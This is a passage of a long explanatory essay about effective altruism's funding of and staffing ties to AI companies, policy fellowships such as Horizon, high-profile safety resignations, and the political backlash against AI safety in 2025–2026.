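Carlsmith's job also shows why the freedom has limits. His team was investigating the beliefs behind its funder's own priorities, and its conclusions supported spending more on AI. He describes trying to write openly enough that a thoughtful reader who distrusted the staff could follow the reasoning and say where it went wrong. That is a sensible safeguard, but he recognised that most of the funder's potential audience would never read the reports that closely. He then moved to Anthropic, and showed the essay to the communications staff of both employers before publishing it, though he made clear that he spoke only for himself.

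Pay clearly affects who takes part, since fewer than a third of the MATS alumni surveyed said they would have come without a stipend. The others were not necessarily motivated by money, because a graduate with debts who sincerely fears an AI catastrophe still has to cover living costs. An unpaid programme would favour people from rich families over those most committed to the work.

It is harder to tell conviction from ambition at the companies, since one job can satisfy both. The giving programme offers a little evidence. Half of Anthropic's staff take part, and they presumably want something besides money, since donating shares doesn't make them rich, even with a generous match and a tax deduction. The other half may give in other ways or not at all. While others fear careerists, Shultz thinks many of the newly rich employees are sincere effective altruists, or at least sympathetic to the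 movement, and objects to their having so much money to direct.

Funders have acknowledged some of their conflicts of interest. When Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its head, Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The siblings later co-founded Anthropic, in which Moskovitz was an early investor. He and Tuna have since moved their stake into a non-profit. A spokesperson said they did so to avoid profiting personally.

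The transfer addresses the concern about private gain, but a charity can also want its investments to grow. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient has promised the foundation shares from its own investments. If the AI investments do well, more families will get bed nets. This interest is much nobler than a billionaire's wish to get richer, so it may be easier to overlook when the same funder pays people to find fault with AI companies.

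The organisations are also connected through their staff. METR tests the models of frontier AI companies, and Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from such companies, while others came from Coefficient and 80,000 Hours. People Transformer interviewed thought those involved generally handled these tensions in good faith. Outsiders have to take that on trust, which is awkward for METR because its value lies in its independence.

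The press has a similar problem. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI. Reporters may write whatever they like with such money, but an editor who hopes for another grant might hesitate to run a story about the donor. Transformer is a good counterexample, since its article criticised the "tight circle" of donors around AI safety even though most of the publication's money came from Coefficient.

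A publication known for its independence can criticise a funder more easily than a researcher whose six-month grant is about to end. Even without a warning or threat, the researcher may decide that it is a bad time to call the funder's favourite project a waste of money. We cannot tell from published criticism how often that happens. An anonymous survey asking grantees what they had held back would be a better test, especially if it included people whose funding had ended.

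## Taking jobs at the companies that build AI

Some of the first companies that tried to build human-level AI had founders who feared it. They thought somebody would eventually build it, and that the world would be safer if careful people did so first. Many effective altruists and rationalists joined these companies for the same reason, while others in both movements thought joining would make a catastrophe more likely.

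### Why the founders started their companies

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence before he, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In an interview on LessWrong the following year, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to Peter Thiel, who became an early investor. Tallinn also invested. According to Transformer, DeepMind offered researchers interested in alignment more money, time and prestige than a university could. Google bought the company in 2014.

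OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit, partly to stop Google from controlling the technology alone. Sam Altman, one of its founders, had written that year that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He also told Elon Musk, in an email that later emerged in a lawsuit, that humanity almost certainly could not stop AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google built it first. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant came with a board seat for Karnofsky, which gave effective altruists some influence over OpenAI.

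Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started the company in 2021. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, has said that his group believed models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that making them safe would take more than increasing their size. He has also said that it is more productive to pursue your own vision than to argue with someone else about theirs.

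The founders had ties to effective altruism before they started the company. Shultz cites a New York Times investigation that traced Amodei's involvement to 2008. In 2010 Amodei wrote a post for GiveWell's blog about whether to give $10,000 to a tuberculosis charity or one that vaccinated children. His sister Daniela's 2017 wedding website described her and Karnofsky as "both excited about effective altruism".

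Both siblings have since distanced themselves from effective altruism. Dario said in 2023 that he was not an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Shultz does not believe them. Their past involvement is well documented, but it does not prove that they run Anthropic on the movement's principles. They have, however, had an obvious reason to avoid the label since Bankman-Fried's fraud.

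### Reasons to join

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thinks that many of the people building AI don't believe in the danger or don't care about it. If Anthropic stopped, he expects they would be delighted to have one less competitor and would find it easier to hire people who want to be at the frontier. He therefore thinks critics misunderstand the race when they assume that every company would like to slow down and keeps going only because the others do.

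A job at a leading company can also give a researcher access to the best models. Outsiders can usually query a commercial model but cannot see its inner workings or change how the company trains it. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, which he could hardly have done from outside. But access varies, and some company employees told Transformer they had little more than academics do.

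Safety methods developed inside one company may spread to others. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) writes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices, and that commercial success gives it more influence over policy. The dates fit that account, but the British government had also asked companies to publish such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have done much the same without Anthropic's example.

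Safety staff can also object when something goes wrong. An employee may know about a rushed test or a broken promise long before any regulator does, and can resign and say so in public. This depends on the employee being free to speak and willing to give up the job.

### Reasons to stay away

The main objection is that people who join to make AI safe end up making it arrive sooner. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, accused the movement of driving a race to produce harmful systems in the name of safety. She does not share effective altruists' fear that AI could cause human extinction, but many people who do share it make the same complaint.

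A training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best example. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Amodei, Legg and Jan Leike, published an influential version in 2017 as a step towards safe AI. OpenAI later used the method to make its language models follow instructions, which helped turn them into ChatGPT. The method made the models better behaved and much easier to sell. Christiano argued in 2023 that the research had been worthwhile, partly because others would soon have built similar products without it.

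Several of Anthropic's founders had also worked on GPT-3 and on the 2020 research showing that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power, a finding that gave AI companies a reason to buy more chips.

Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a rush by competitors. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the rush began anyway. Anthropic released its own chatbot the following March. This supports Karnofsky's view that one company's restraint achieves little, though it also shows how quickly a cautious company can feel forced to compete.

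A second objection is that safety researchers make a company look more responsible than it is. Transformer describes "safety-washing", in which leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic and then present their own safety work as a reason to let them build it quickly. A good reputation also attracts staff. Fortune (2024) reported that engineers might avoid companies they considered reckless, and that Anthropic had benefited most. Some of the engineers a company attracts this way will make its models more capable rather than work on safety.

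Staff may also become less willing to criticise their employer. They may hold shares that will be worth a lot if the company does well, and Transformer found that Bay Area safety researchers typically had close friends or partners at the AI companies. Holding shares can make an employee's warning more credible, because they are speaking against their own financial interest, but employees who keep quiet are much harder to notice.

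### What staff may publish

Researchers at AI companies used to have more freedom. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure, even as the business grew. From about 2022, as competition increased, OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish and post online.

A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously for fear of retaliation, described the review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right. The employee said people avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer claims about AI's benefits faced a "much, much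 lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

These are the recollections of a few people who left. Some secrecy is also justified, because a paper on how to break a model's safeguards could help criminals. But Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, also cited the limits on publishing as one reason he left in October 2024. If the accounts are accurate, outsiders cannot safely conclude that a company has found few problems just because it has published few.

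### The OpenAI board dispute

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who removed him had clear ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley was a trustee of Effective Ventures. The other two were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo.

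OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to put humanity's interests ahead of investors', which had made a seat on it seem valuable. But after the board fired Altman, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within five days of the firing, the company had agreed to take Altman back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

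Many commentators blamed effective altruism. The journalist Garrison Lovely examined the movement's links to the board and the charge that it had a "strange detachment from practical expertise". The board handled the dismissal badly, giving staff almost no explanation while Altman's supporters organised. But the dispute may have had little to do with AI safety. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and misled it, including about the company's safety processes.

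OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but the staff and Microsoft could have rebuilt the company elsewhere, so the board had to back down.

### The people who left

OpenAI lost many of its best-known safety researchers in 2024. Sutskever and Leike, who led a team working on aligning superintelligent AI, resigned in May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He joined Anthropic within weeks, and Fortune noted that he was not the first OpenAI leader to do so.

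Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly when AGI arrived. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in May, OpenAI stopped enforcing them and Kokotajlo kept his shares. In June, Hilton, Kokotajlo and eleven other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks without retaliation.

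These departures are evidence both for and against joining. Safety staff had failed to get the resources they wanted, but they learned things that outsiders could not have known, and the publicity led OpenAI to change at least one harmful policy. Their leaving also meant that OpenAI had fewer people to make the case for caution. Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left, and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble.

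The best-known resignation of 2026 was that of Jacob Coxon, 27, from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he resigned on 8 September and left the industry. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake, and said that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build superintelligence.

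Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at over 10 per cent and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed at the company. Days later, Amodei published an essay calling for companies and countries to "pace" the development of frontier AI and admit more outside observers (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing, but Amodei could easily have been planning the essay already.

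Ben Goertzel, who has long worked on building AGI himself, says in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon belonged to the effective altruist network before taking either job, and that the network helped to orchestrate the publicity. Even if so, Coxon could have meant what he said, and Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. Coxon also reportedly left two months before his shares vested, and giving up that money suggests he wanted more than attention.

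### Whether to advertise the jobs

The 2024 resignations started an argument about 80,000 Hours, whose job board included vacancies at OpenAI. That summer Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, asked the charity to remove them. He argued that OpenAI had broken its promises to safety staff and behaved recklessly, so a charity that wanted to reduce the danger from AI should not send it talented people.

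80,000 Hours kept listing some of OpenAI's safety and security jobs. The charity's staff defended this by saying that a listing did not endorse the whole employer, and that good people in those jobs could still do a great deal to reduce the risk. But many readers will take a listing as a recommendation despite any disclaimer, because they come to the board looking for jobs that do good. The charity can count the people it places at OpenAI, but that count doesn't show whether they made the company safer or only helped it look safe.

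### The critics of 2026

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, objects to this whole style of reasoning. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Torres calls effective altruism a "dangerous cult" and Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Torres notes that MacAskill encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn to give, and had defended working even for "immoral organizations" if the worker donated enough. The same argument could also justify working for a company that might end the world.

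In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) blames efforts to build a "Digital God" on a wider group of "dangerous ideologies" and announces plans for an institute to oppose them. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven of these ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

80,000 Hours has taken a stricter position than the one Torres attacks. It advises people, in nearly all cases, not to take a job that does serious direct harm, even if they expect the benefits to be greater. People can still disagree about which jobs at an AI company do serious harm. For example, a researcher who tests models for deception can reasonably claim that their work is different from that of an engineer who trains the next model.

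Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, worries about what some employees might do deliberately. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he criticises total utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, no matter whose it is. If AI systems could feel, and could get more happiness than humans from the same resources, the right act under this view would be to give them almost everything.

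Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can guarantee the survival of 10 billion happy people by keeping tight control of AI. If it gives up control, there will be a trillion equally happy AIs, but also a 10 per cent chance that humans die out.

Keep control: 10 billion happy lives

Give up control: 1 trillion + (0.9 × 10 billion) = 1.009 trillion happy lives

A total utilitarian would give up control even if human extinction were certain. Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but he fears they might still risk it, for instance by releasing a powerful AI after voters had decided to keep humans in charge. He says effective altruists hold the main alignment posts at OpenAI and DeepMind and are numerous at Anthropic. He calls utilitarian influence on AI an "insider threat" that the US government should eventually block.

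Hendrycks is right about where total utilitarianism can lead, but his evidence about company staff is much weaker. He relies largely on friendships, marriages and career histories. He also cites a guess by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior. That figure covers the whole profession and doesn't show how many of these people are effective altruists. Hendrycks has himself advised Musk's company xAI, though TIME reports that he took only $1 a year and no equity.

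Some effective altruists welcomed the essay. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on the EA Forum, called it well informed and urged the movement to be ready with an answer. One reader replied that an unwelcome conclusion does not refute a moral principle, since impartiality would also have been unwelcome to slave owners. Another objected that Hendrycks's alternative, in which people give more weight to those they are more closely connected to, might also excuse racism.

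Connor Williams makes a related charge about "handoverism", the belief that humanity should hand control of its future to an all-powerful AI. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) calls the belief mainstream among effective altruists and influential at Anthropic, and cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it. Amodei had rejected the idea a week earlier, for himself and for Anthropic, but Williams finds that hard to reconcile with Amodei's own writing and with more explicit statements by other leaders at the company. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) calls for "humanists" to take the lead instead of effective altruists.

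The idea has open supporters, though they attach conditions. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for letting AIs make most high-stakes decisions, but only once they are "aligned, coherent, and well-tested". Someone who believes this has strong reason to work hard on safety first. They may still want a future that most people would reject, which is Williams's most serious complaint.

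Other critics think the companies' warnings about AI are a sales pitch. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the companies' leaders, including Legg and Altman, were giving the same warnings before they founded the companies. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but people who sincerely fear AI can still make the danger worse.

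### What would have happened otherwise

Outsiders can check who founded the companies, where safety researchers work and what people said when they left, but nobody can observe how AI would have developed if none of these people had worked there. By McAleese's count, roughly one in seven technical safety researchers worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI in 2025, and the true share is probably higher.

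A simple model shows why people who agree about the danger of AI can disagree about whether to work at the companies building it. Suppose a safety-minded company has a one-in-three chance of leading the field, and its lead would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Its presence also makes all the companies hurry, which adds some risk no matter which one leads.

change in risk = points added by hurrying − (1/3 × 10 points)

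The company makes the world safer only if the hurry adds less than about 3.3 points. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and Karnofsky and Gebru would presumably choose very different ones.

CA23 doubts that leading would help much. CA23 describes Anthropic's strategy as racing to the most capable AI it can control, then using its lead to do alignment research before going further, but expects that lead to be under a month, which leaves very little time for research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the value of leading depends on how hard alignment is. He credits Anthropic with taking stands that hurt its own interests and having a relatively strong safety culture, and thinks that might be enough if its methods can solve the problems. If the problems are much harder, he thinks the outlook is grim whoever leads. He is also unimpressed by a leaked bill drafted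 by Anthropic, which would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than nothing.

Even a company that keeps to its principles at considerable cost may not change what happens. On 27 February 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from federal contracts because it would not allow its AI to be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that rivals, notably OpenAI, quickly stepped in.

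According to the record on openparliament.ca, Krueger told Canadian MPs that AI developers are wrong to think nobody can stop this race, because it depends on huge supplies of chips and energy that governments could restrict. If he is right, people deciding whether to join a careful company have reason to consider both how it compares with a careless one and whether their work there would make it easier or harder for governments to stop all the companies.

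## Placing people in government, and the political reaction

Governments can regulate AI sensibly only if some of their staff understand it, but most people who understand it work elsewhere. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that less than 1 per cent of AI PhD graduates enter the US government. It also quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Donors worried about AI began paying to reduce this shortage of expertise several years before ChatGPT came out.

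### How a policy fellowship works

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington, trains people who know about AI or biotechnology, helps them find a position in a government office or think tank, and pays them while they work there. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, got the idea while hiring for a think tank in 2019. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls that technical people were risky to hire because they had no policy experience, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI.

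Horizon accepts applicants ranging from final-year students to senior professionals. They need no policy experience, according to the careers office at Rutgers, but must be eligible to work in the US and willing to live in Washington. An advertisement on the jobs site PCDN lists written questions, interviews and short paid work tests as parts of the application process.

Successful applicants spend about ten weeks in part-time training, mostly online, where they learn how policy is made and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts, and a placement goes ahead only if both sides agree. Fellows work full-time for their hosts for one or two years, and can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress. One data scientist went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces limits on exports of advanced chips. He studied whether those limits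 could reduce risks from AI and biology combined, and got an offer to continue in government.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists starting pay for the 2027 cohort of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and $190,000 for senior fellows, plus $17,000 towards benefits. In 2023, junior fellows got $70,000 and most others $105,000. Zwetsloot did not want to match technology companies' pay, because high pay would attract people who would never accept a government salary later. Even with the benefits money, a mid-level fellow earns about a quarter less than an Anthropic fellow would over a full year.

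The host gets a specialist without paying for one, and decides what the fellow does. Some of the work has nothing to do with AI; an early fellow helped run the government's programme of free Covid tests and masks.

Most fellows stay in the field. Founders Pledge reported early on that everyone who had finished the fellowship had remained in policy or public service. By 2025 Horizon had dozens of alumni, and a notice reposted by Rise advertised that more than 90 per cent had moved into full-time roles. As with MATS, some of them would probably have entered the field without the fellowship. The fellows Founders Pledge interviewed thought Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision, which is better evidence of an effect than the 90 per cent figure.

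Horizon also has programmes for people who are less sure. Its Career Accelerator offers part-time training and grants of up to $100,000 per participant, according to Mediabistro's listing *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*. Horizon recruits partly through effective altruism, whose opportunities board carried the listing *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, but also through ordinary university careers offices.

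### Who funds Horizon

Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and gave almost $3 million for its first class in 2022. Zwetsloot ran the project independently and always planned to turn it into a separate organisation with several funders. By one measure, he succeeded. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which summarises tax filings, lists 11 grantmakers that gave $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024, though their grants were very unequal in size.

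| Source of grants, 2022–2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation | $11.8 million | 39% |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5 million | 25% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5 million | 21% |
| Eight others | $4.3 million | 14% |

The second and third grantmakers manage donor-advised funds, so the filings do not show whose money they passed on. Moskovitz and Tuna provided at least 39 per cent of the total, and more than 80 per cent if all the money from those two grantmakers was also theirs. The smaller gifts that Granted AI lists, such as $75,000 from the Packard Foundation and $10,000 from the Maurice Amado Foundation, would not fund a fellowship of this size for long.

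Horizon gives some of its money to other organizations. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* lists $544,000 for the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 for TechCongress and $150,000 for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The last two run fellowships that place technical people in Congress, so Horizon's donors also help fund its closest equivalents.

### The think tanks

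Zwetsloot had been hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, whose main funder was also Open Philanthropy. CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, has moved between such organisations and government. He held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, then took charge of RAND, a much older and larger think tank. He also sat on Horizon's advisory board for a time. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cites a description of him as a "luminary in the effective altruist community".

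Matheny's critics think he brought too much of that community with him. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) uses official records to show that he hired staff under a little-known law. Both he and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and the staff went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Hiring former colleagues is common in any White House, and a policy that suits Anthropic may also suit the country. But if the president thought these advisers were independent of each other, he might have wanted to know that they had the same backer.

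The main British equivalent is the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which grew out of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Its fellows do supervised research for a few months and leave with written work to show an employer, while Horizon's fellows learn mainly by doing a policy job.

### Politico's reporting and what followed

In October 2023 the news site Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some of their hosts were helping to write the first American rules on AI. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also feared rules that would protect leading AI companies from competition.

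Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, called it "a conflict of interest" for fellows to work on policy in which their funder had a stake. Horizon replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology. The next month Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon would refuse money from any donor who seemed to want specific policy outcomes.

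That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose fellowships date from the 1970s. Congress had thus long accepted arrangements like Horizon's, though the companies' involvement could equally suggest that it had been too permissive.

The Washington Examiner later counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, along with others at the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. Its reporting concentrated on export controls, which many effective altruists support because they slow the spread of powerful AI. Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee described her as "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, was hosting a fellow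 when he introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025, which would have made chipmakers offer their best chips to American customers before selling them to countries such as China.

Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Even if the fellow wrote it, Banks may have wanted it anyway, because hawks on China favour export controls for military reasons. Having a fellow in the office was also not enough to get the bill passed. The Senate added it to its annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final version after Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against it.

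### Expertise or influence

Horizon's strongest defence is how individual fellows behave. Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner identified a fellow who had taken instructions from a donor. Elected politicians and their staff choose whether to accept a fellow and what to do with the fellow's advice. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments and against burdensome regulation.

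Donors can steer policy, as they can steer research, by choosing what to fund. In 2023 nearly all of Horizon's fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, two of Open Philanthropy's main concerns, and only one worked on space. A senator with a small budget who can get a free AI specialist, but not a free housing specialist, will probably do more about AI. Horizon's policy of refusing donors with specific aims does not prevent this, because a donor who only wants Congress to take AI seriously can get that from any competent fellow.

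Whether that influence is undue depends partly on what Congress would otherwise have heard. AI companies employ lobbyists and pay for fellows of their own, and few members have the staff to check what a company tells them. Fifteen fellows in a Congress of 535 members could not outweigh the companies, although a fellow may matter a good deal in an office where nobody else understands AI. The fellows' influence would be less worrying if Horizon had more large donors, and easier for outsiders to judge if Horizon named the people behind the donor-advised funds.

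Nobody has tested whether the fellows affected policy. A researcher could compare offices that hosted a fellow with offices that wanted one but did not agree on a match, and see whether their bills and votes on AI diverged afterwards. The sample would be small, but the comparison would still be more informative than a list of fellows' former employers.

Horizon has tried to show that it can work with conservatives. In August 2026 it and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, held a three-day workshop in Washington for people considering careers in AI policy. The programme, described in Harvard's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop*, covered free speech, child protection and jobs as well as export controls and cybersecurity. The previous year's workshop had 42 participants, some of whom now work at or with the White House science office, the government's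 AI testing centre and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The Foundation for American Innovation also takes Horizon fellows and runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which some workshop participants have joined.

Some on the right think such partnerships disguise partisan groups as bipartisan ones. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) quotes a complaint about groups that "hire enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while their donors, working staff and aims remain Democratic. Horizon's nine Republican placements and six Democratic ones show that Republican offices wanted the fellows, but they don't refute the complaint, since any organisation that wanted influence would have sought out the party in power. A joint workshop also gives conservatives some say over whom participants meet and what they hear, which a front organisation would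 be unlikely to give up.

### Recruiting for government AI institutes

The British government hired people who were already working on AI safety. In 2023 it set up a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had helped to found GovAI and worked on governance at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had done safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Krueger was one of its first research directors. Their careers do not show whether any of them would call themselves effective altruists.

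The US created its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and in April 2024 appointed Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. Few people were better qualified, since he had helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT. But the month before, VentureBeat had reported that some NIST staff opposed his expected appointment because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise NIST's objectivity. This opposition arose under Biden, more than two years before the Trump administration targeted the movement.

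In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. In April 2026 it chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he was out after four days. The Washington Post reported that the White House pushed him out because senior advisers had not been told of the appointment and worried about his close association with an AI company, according to International Business Times' *Another AI Leader In The Trump Admin Has Quit* (2026). The Commerce Department said instead that it had picked someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

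Neither account mentions effective altruism. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes Burns's removal to his ties to a company. A government has good reason to worry about someone testing a former employer's products, but the administration was already fighting with this company. A rule against hiring from AI companies would also exclude many of the people who know most about testing frontier models.

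His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July without giving a reason, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. By then the government had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that, according to two former officials, the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would alter the centre's findings, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more money.

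The centre's budget was only $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's and almost exactly what Horizon received in grants in an average year from 2022 to 2024. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, was not content with that. In June 2026 he praised the centre's "informed experts" in *CAISI Letter* and argued that the country would need their research more as businesses adopted AI.

### The attacks of 2026

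The Trump administration was hostile to AI safety from the start. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. That November David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Fortune (2025) summarises as an alleged $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar who had documented hundreds of groups calling for strict regulation or a moratorium and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors.

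The donors are real and their money is concentrated. But Sacks also needed to show that the campaign had caused the distrust, and he couldn't show this with a list of grants. People might distrust AI because they fear for their jobs or privacy, regardless of who pays for the campaigns.

The dispute became more serious when it reached the armed forces. After Anthropic refused in February 2026 to drop its limits on military use of its AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of using effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Anthropic's leaders reject the effective altruist label, but Hegseth treated the contract dispute as an ideological one.

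Relations briefly looked as if they might improve. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, written by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, describes officials reconsidering their contempt for AI safety after seeing what a new frontier model could do. But in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's models, which the company then took offline. The White House said Anthropic had given access to an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking complained that the company had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences".

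The most direct attacks on the movement came in September. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had just drawn huge attention to the risk of extinction. Calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies added to that attention, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Trump responded that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

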